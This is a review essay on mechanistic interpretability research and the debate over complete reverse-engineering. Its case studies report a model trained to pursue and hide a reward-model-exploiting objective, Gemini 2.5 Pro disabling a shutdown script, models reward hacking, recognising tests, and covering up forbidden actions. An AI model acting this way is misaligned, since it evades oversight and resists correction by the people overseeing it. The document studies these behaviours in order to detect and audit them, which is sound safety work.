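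In the same issue, the team corrected its own papers. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, from earlier that year, had measured the specificity of its example features but not their sensitivity, meaning how often a feature is active when its concept is present. To measure sensitivity, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each concept. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The features for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not respond, even to snippets rated 9 or 10 out of 10. For example, the brain science feature missed a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system. Other features often responded to the missed snippets, so a concept may be spread over several related features, but the team could not account for all the misses.

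Members of the team had also tried to reproduce a result from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of tables showing which words an attention head in a one-layer model attends to and what it then predicts. Whether the tables made sense depended on small details of training. In the best runs, 25% to 75% of the entries were interpretable. The note recommends suspicion when the figure is below about 10%, because the reader may be seeing patterns that aren't there.

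The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* addresses the large number of feature activations in a transcript. If 100 features are active at each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 activations to look through. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the whole reply and trained an SAE on the averages, which leaves 100. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary, per-token features mostly concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The overall results were mixed. Given a reply's averaged features, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, picked the right reply out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features. But it chose the averaged features as the better description of the reply 77% of the time.

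The October note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates* improves the Jacobian lens, a tool from an earlier Anthropic paper. The lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. The original averages gradients from many token positions, and some gradients are so noisy that they spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones.

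Some of the ideas in such reports lead to larger studies. The toy model of interference weights first appeared as a preliminary note in 2025, and a study of a small language model followed in 2026. The averaged SAEs had already been described in a full paper when the June note came out. Other ideas are not taken further. Google DeepMind's March 2025 update describes a new training penalty that removes SAE features active on a large share of tokens, which often seem uninterpretable. In the comments, a reader objected that these features might be real and that the penalty might only break them up. The researchers agreed that this was plausible and said they would have checked further if they were continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to release the idea than not.

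Progress reports let other researchers learn about problems months earlier, and about results that would never have made a paper. But the claims in them have few controls. Early reports can also overrate a new method, because it usually looks best before anyone has tried hard to beat it with an old one.

### Detecting harmful intent

The most influential of these reports is the March 2025 update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, they tested whether SAEs help with a task that matters for other reasons, and compared them with a simple alternative. The task was to detect users' harmful requests, including those that contain a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's refusals.

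The alternative was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in an activation vector. Such a probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and therefore to work better on new kinds of prompt.

They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless while keeping them harmful-looking, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not used to train the probes.

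The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt (guessing gives 0.5). The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on fresh prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

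They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The table shows how much performance the probes lost:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

This comparison is more informative than the one with sparse probes because the probe could use every feature in the dictionary. The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but more than 15 times as large on new kinds of prompt with either SAE. The reconstruction lacked something the probe needed to generalise.

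Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may also have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. Or it may have learned the accidental patterns as well as the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The test also left no real room for an SAE to do better, since the linear probe scored 0.999, but Smith and colleagues said they would have been content with a close second.

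SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the data. One SAE feature that responded to question marks separated the two collections very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues then cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as much as it helped the SAEs.

### More comparisons with simple methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse probes with other probes on a wide variety of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, sparse probes rarely performed best, and had an advantage only when many labels were wrong or perhaps when there were few examples. SAEs also seemed good at finding flaws in datasets. In one well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a single SAE feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately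 as the labels, which contained many errors. But simpler methods could find such flaws too, such as looking at the text that most strongly activates an ordinary linear probe.

The team had published a more favourable report a few months earlier. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the final results substantially more negative. The researchers say they repeatedly got promising results from SAEs, but the improvement disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong competitor. They had wanted SAEs to win, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the negative result.

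AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, also covers steering. SAEs did worse than methods trained on labelled examples, and asking for the desired text in the prompt worked best. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results for using SAEs to remove knowledge from models. They cite work at Apollo Research, too, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

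There are exceptions. Anthropic researchers found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method can outperform a probe on a single token but doesn't systematically outperform a probe that uses attention to combine tokens. In another study, removing SAE features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a type of search pattern, when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider this a rather contrived task with an unusually simple concept.

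The exception closest to mechanistic interpretability is a debiasing experiment. A classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to use gender as a clue. Samuel Marks and colleagues looked at the SAE features that the classifier depended on and removed those that a person judged to be about gender. Unlike most other methods, this needed no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The gain came partly from knowing what the classifier used, so the experiment is a small example of knowledge of a mechanism being useful. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on this task too. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than expected, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

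Of these comparisons, only this one really tested knowledge of a mechanism. A detector just has to read a representation, regardless of how the model uses it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Investigating an unfamiliar model may suit interpretability better than sorting prompts, because the investigator doesn't know in advance what to look for. In 2025 Marks and other Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases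 and conceal that it was doing so.

Three teams found the objective, all with access to the training data, and the team without access failed. SAEs were among the successful tools, but it is doubtful how much they added. Investigators used SAE features mainly as an index to incriminating text, which helped them trace odd behaviour back to the documents. Marks later acknowledged that searching the data by meaning, with no interpretability, had been a good alternative. In a later version of the exercise with AI agents as investigators, an SAE helped only if its own training data included the invented documents.

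The exercise has a great advantage over most tests because the organisers knew the answer and the teams didn't. But the organisers had planted the objective using documents that described it in plain words, which are well suited to a text search. A real model could acquire a bad objective that no document describes.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the same model with a new tool. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

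1. The verbaliser receives an activation h, in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a vector R(z).

Training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, and the verbaliser by reinforcement, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to closer reconstructions. Both are first trained on summaries of text written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. After this initial training, the explanations account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

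The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But explanations often contain invented details. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Longer training didn't make false claims noticeably rarer.

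Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language, well before the reply began and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples. This is the best of the cases because the explanations led to a prediction that could be checked outside the model, in the training data. However, someone might have found the cause about as quickly by thinking about the symptom alone.

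In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The investigators did learn something about a mechanism here, but they learned it from the graph, and the NLA's explanations only helped them decide where to look.

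NLAs also produced evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on the company's website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if the explanation for any of 50 random tokens mentioned a test. Under that rule, even if the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test at only one token in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count. The comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. The rate generally fell when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards representing the situation as a test, and fell when they steered it away. They did not compare NLAs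 with linear probes, which they say might also work.

In the hidden-objective exercise, an AI investigator that had an NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same general text found features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. When the investigator could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

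The verbaliser began as a copy of the tampered model, so it might have written about reward models using knowledge stored in its own weights rather than information in the activation. However, NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and the layer shouldn't matter so much if stored knowledge were the only source. The distinction makes little difference to an auditor, since the tool found something true either way, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

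Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box. It can't show which part of an activation led to a claim, how representations combine across layers, or what algorithm the model runs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that NLAs therefore give neither understanding nor reliable monitoring. This seems too harsh for auditing, where a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. The objection is stronger against using NLAs as an alarm, and they are also too slow for that because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.

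### Neurons and probes as detectors

Neurons don't need such training. In their November 2026 work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the text that activates them, automated descriptions and the Jacobian lens. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search because they use a model's representation of the text, though detectors built from labelled examples usually did better still. Neurons may still be the better choice, despite being slightly less accurate, when someone needs a detector for a new kind of text at once and has no examples of it.

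Research on "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, came closer to describing a mechanism. Shone and Dunlap studied several unlearning methods that lower a model's score on questions about cybersecurity, and compared each neuron before and after unlearning. Most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the comparison helped show how. Even a partial account of what had changed inside the model was useful in itself, because a low score could not have shown whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

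Linear probes are finding practical uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating on its task to earn a reward. The probes read a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and they need little enough computation to run in real time. Marks argues that if a probe serves only as a classifier and nobody uses the direction it finds, it belongs with the simple methods that interpretability has to beat. Marks would therefore not count these probes as a success for interpretability.

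### Whether a failed test counts against an explanation

Marks also disputed what the harmful-intent test had shown. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly and completely into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, and the negative result doesn't show that the concepts are wrong.

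Another commenter made the related point that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one in the labels. For example, it might match the researchers' idea of harmful intent only 98% of the time. A linear probe trained on the labels will learn the researchers' concept, while a good SAE should find the model's. The SAE would then score worse because it had described the model correctly. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse, as a fairer test of an explanation.

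Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the change of mind about SAEs also had other causes. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had known defects such as absorption, and the few successes seemed niche. Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as researchers had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. Nanda also thought the size of the gap mattered, since a method that had found the right concepts should at least have come close.

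Marks's reasoning is sound, because an explanation's lack of practical use need not weaken the evidence for it. The rotation account of modular addition is among the best-supported explanations in the field, though it doesn't help anyone add numbers. Its support comes from predictions about the network's weights and about what happens when researchers remove parts of the network.

But SAEs had much less support of that kind, and many researchers had justified the investment by what SAEs would make possible, so repeated failures do count against that justification. Marks's objection also doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, because that test did not limit the probe to a few features. The SAE's reconstruction had lost information that a linear probe could use in the original activations. That loss is a defect in the SAE as a description of the activations, regardless of its intended use.

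The same caution applies to successes, because an NLA can lead an auditor to the right answer with a partly invented explanation, and a probe can detect cheating without anyone knowing how the model decides to cheat. Evidence that the model uses the described mechanism still has to come from interventions on the model.

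## The dispute over complete reverse-engineering

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic. Some researchers think the field is abandoning this goal too early, while some critics think it never made sense. Their arguments are hard to compare, partly because people mean different things by a complete explanation.

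### What would count as complete

A complete explanation, taken literally, would account for every weight in a network. Research on modular addition comes close to this for very small networks. A language model also has interference weights, and a complete explanation would have to show that these are harmless.

People also have to be able to use a complete account of a model. A commenter on Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) thinks "full human understanding" is unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about the model without delegating the job to another system. Models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Even with plenty of time to look up the relevant parts, the person couldn't be certain of an answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

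A much smaller target is to explain one behaviour on a defined set of inputs. The 12-node circuit that closes quotation marks in a weight-sparse transformer roughly meets it. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might be able to divide all the relevant inputs into small sets and explain the model on each, without any single explanation holding for all of them. If so, they could explain one behaviour after another without ever explaining the whole network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter target by requiring an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps, but a match on one set of inputs is no evidence about a very different set.

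Many safety arguments need a guarantee that a certain mechanism is absent. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the old hope as reverse-engineering the whole model to be sure that it contains no deception. In principle, such a guarantee doesn't require explaining every weight. Suppose the explained part of a model always puts the logit of a harmful action at least 10 below that of a harmless one, and the unexplained part can never shift the difference by more than 4. The model will then give the harmless action the higher logit on every input, even if nobody knows what the unexplained part does. Compact proofs use this kind of reasoning, but so far only for tiny networks.

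### Whether networks are too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large models have no short mechanistic explanation. Their argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is roughly this:

1. An explanation is useful only if a person can grasp it, which ideally means that it fits in short-term memory. They suggest about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
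2. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes.
3. If a paragraph could capture what those weights do, developers could probably make the model orders of magnitude smaller.
4. A short and accurate explanation of such a model is therefore unlikely to exist.

They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly argued in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

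This is a good argument against trying to explain a network in one paragraph, but few researchers are trying to do that. Engineers maintain operating systems with millions of lines of code that none of them could memorise, because they can read one part at a time. But programmers deliberately keep the parts of a program separate, and training doesn't require a network's parts to be separate, so someone who understands one part still has to find out whether distant parts interfere with it.

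Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Both study patterns at a higher level, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should too. They favour representation engineering, an approach from their own research that reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

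Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Researchers do have a practical advantage, since they can run the same input a thousand times and change any number in the network. But a deterministic system need not have a short explanation. A weather simulation is also a deterministic program that people wrote, and nobody can work out next week's forecast by reading its code. People also designed the network's architecture and training, but not the procedure it learned. Modern models are also less closed than Potts suggests. The DeepMind team points out that they increasingly depend on random sampling, long exchanges and outside tools, which makes the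 whole process much more complicated than the single pass that most circuit studies examine.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a good deal by identifying its core features, but they argue that this loses the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases. They are also often where the risks are, so an explanation that leaves them out would fail where safety researchers need it most.

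Knowing a mechanism does sometimes reveal exceptions. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict that a model would misread long nested lists. However, that error followed from the mechanism they had found. A separate, undiscovered mechanism could cause errors that researchers could not predict from the circuit. The DeepMind team similarly describes networks as having some prominent structure that people can read, plus a long tail of messy heuristics on which researchers have made little progress. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the readable part is worth having by itself.

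### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including images generated to activate neurons, saliency maps, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also cite the Chinchilla study, which took months of intensive work and only partly explained the model's multiple-choice answers. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend that funders scale the research down but not end it.

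Saliency maps don't belong on this list, because they were never meant to recover a mechanism. Potts also gives examples of interpretability leading to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image networks to find a network with record accuracy, and the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. But Potts counts almost any careful analysis of networks as interpretability, so some of these successes don't support reverse-engineering in particular.

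In August 2025, Potts largely agreed with the critics about safety. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun to flatter its users and agree with them far too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, neither the discovery nor the fix involved analysing the model's circuits. In the near term, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of behaviour, while investing in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

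### What the unexplained part might hide

The incompleteness argument is about what an explanation leaves out. Applied to deception, it has these steps:

1. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers must show that no part of it acts as one on any input.
2. Every existing account of a large language model leaves part of the model unexplained.
3. The unexplained part could contain such a mechanism, perhaps one that only rare inputs trigger.
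4. No existing account can therefore rule out deception.

The DeepMind team reports that the unexplained part is more than noise, which supports the third step. When researchers make an SAE larger, it captures concepts that were previously in the error term.

This is a sound argument about guarantees, and Nanda accepts its conclusion. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarises this view as a warning that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

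The best reply is that most safety work doesn't need a guarantee. Researchers can discover a dangerous mechanism without understanding the rest of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without showing that every other organ is healthy. A search that finds nothing should also make people somewhat more confident that the mechanism is absent, if the search would probably have found it had it been there.

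That condition may not hold for long. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that using a detector tends to undermine it. If developers train a model until the detector stops responding, or keep choosing the versions on which it responds least, they may end up with a model that behaves the same way but represents the behaviour differently. The commenter thinks a fuller understanding might be less vulnerable to this and would help developers correct the cause. This argument supports going further than a detector, but it doesn't show that a complete account is possible.

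As a compromise, researchers can give up on proof but still aim for a much more reliable answer than simple methods provide. The commenter who discussed full human understanding used to be more optimistic about this approach. But self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it hard to reason informally from a partial circuit to what the model will do. The commenter also doubted that this reduced aim should still be called ambitious.

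### The case for continuing

Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained weight-sparse transformers, defends the aim of fully understanding networks, writing in a personal capacity. Gao argues in part that outward behaviour often fits several explanations. A scheming model, which hides its real aims from its developers, may give the same answers in tests as an honest one. Programmers face a milder version of this problem when they debug by printing a few values at a time, which gives them a sketchy and often misleading picture. A debugger, which lets them inspect the running program, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way.

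Sometimes a method that takes much less work than reverse-engineering can decide between explanations. The DeepMind team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where it solved maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added a sentence making clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

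But this method worked because the model wrote down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gao's argument for looking inside models therefore seems stronger at the end of 2026 than when Gao made it, though it supports developing better tools of any kind as well as pursuing complete understanding.

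Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to remain useful as AI changes. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict correctly whether it will work on a very different system than developers who found it by trial and error, who can only wait for it to fail. The DeepMind team replies that much of the field's work doesn't carry over to new systems, and that it is hard to know in advance which knowledge will. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models fairly closely, so it prefers to study the newest models directly.

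Gao also argues that progress is measurable, even without an exact definition of full understanding. One test is to replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. Another is to apply causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to a proposed circuit. Gao sees clear improvement since the IOI study of 2022. The circuit in that study has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

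Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret, but guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models. Gao also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for measurable progress, though a sceptic could just as reasonably take it as a sign of how far away the final goal is. Gao suggests an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a goal. Patterns found there might make GPT-2 easier to explain.

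The DeepMind team objects to measuring progress in this way at all. Its researchers spent the first half of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity, and felt they had learned little. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error made possible. The team wants to judge ambitious projects by their results on practical tasks, whereas Gao would judge them by whether explanations pass increasingly strict tests, on the assumption that the practical benefits may come much later.

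### Whether the main obstacle was a misdiagnosis

Cammarata concludes for a different reason that the outlook for the field may be far better than it seemed. If researchers misread the evidence for superposition, as Cammarata argues, they spent years using SAEs to approximate networks that they could have studied directly. They can now go back to examining neurons and their connections, with AI agents running large numbers of experiments.

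Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The DeepMind team's own list of obstacles helps explain why: superposition, the errors of SAEs and similar methods, self-repair, the complexity of models that use sampling and tools, and the high cost of models designed to be interpretable. If Cammarata is right, superposition is much less serious, and the SAE errors and the high cost matter less because researchers can work with ordinary neurons. Self-repair and the complexity of long, tool-using tasks remain. Cammarata also accepts that readable neurons are not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much depends on combinations of them.

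### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim. It had reduced its research on SAEs earlier in 2025. It kept most of its tools, including probes, steering and SAEs, and still uses SAEs to find things nobody thought to look for. It also widened its scope to include methods that don't look inside the model, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

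Under the new approach, researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then look for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first. In one project the team supervised, the goal was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. In the proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the activation directions for the unwanted concept during training.

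The team's main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda said in the talk that the long search for near-complete understanding had been useless here, and that a simple subtraction had worked.

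The subtracted direction might have contained something related to bad behaviour, in which case the 8% would partly be a side effect. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened. Even if the result is right, it shows only that one important problem had a simple solution. This is good evidence that useful work can be done before we have complete understanding, but not that every important problem can be solved without it.

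Several people object that practical tests will crowd out discovery. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that reviewers compare interpretability methods, which take extra work, with simple methods that don't, so the projects that survive are the ones that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything.

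The DeepMind team concedes that the first objection may be right, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. Its recommendation is for the next researcher to join the field, not everyone in it. The team believes curiosity-driven research is already over-represented because people enjoy it, and advises researchers to explore for a fixed time, ideally two weeks, before looking for an objective check. A proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone, or try to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. This answers part of the second objection, but a project such as Gao's interpretable GPT-1 could take years to pass such a test.

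### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that this changed substantially during 2026. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It tries to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

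Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Models are revealing less of their thinking in writing, so developers need other ways to monitor them. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce, while progress has been faster on tools that put activations into words, such as the one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

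The two teams changed course in similar but not identical ways:

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Near-complete reverse-engineering | A full account of mechanisms, built from interpretable components |
| What it gave up | That aim, and SAEs as a research priority | That aim as the main focus |
| What it kept | Probes, steering, SAEs for discovery, limited exploration | Basic research on how models think and generalise |
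| When work should pay off | Within about 10 years, preferably 2 to 5 | At once or within 6 to 18 months |

They also differ in how they explore. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not much help along the way. The research on Sonnet 4.5 began because the team was curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The DeepMind team thinks exploring this freely suits a group with early access to new models and unusually good judgement, but doesn't recommend it to most researchers.

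These plans are much more modest than the hopes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed in an April 2025 essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he expected an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He also wrote that better interpretability could help developers set bounds on a model's possible errors, which would let companies use AI where a few mistakes could do great harm.

An MRI and a bound on errors are very different targets. A hospital scan can reveal a problem without explaining the whole body, and it can miss things. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that brain scans show which areas are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so they think the comparison fits their higher-level approach better than reverse-engineering. Anthropic's new monitoring tools are a step towards this kind of scan, and Amodei's earliest date is still more than three years away. Firmly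 bounding errors is closer to guaranteeing that a mechanism is absent, and that is not now either team's main goal.
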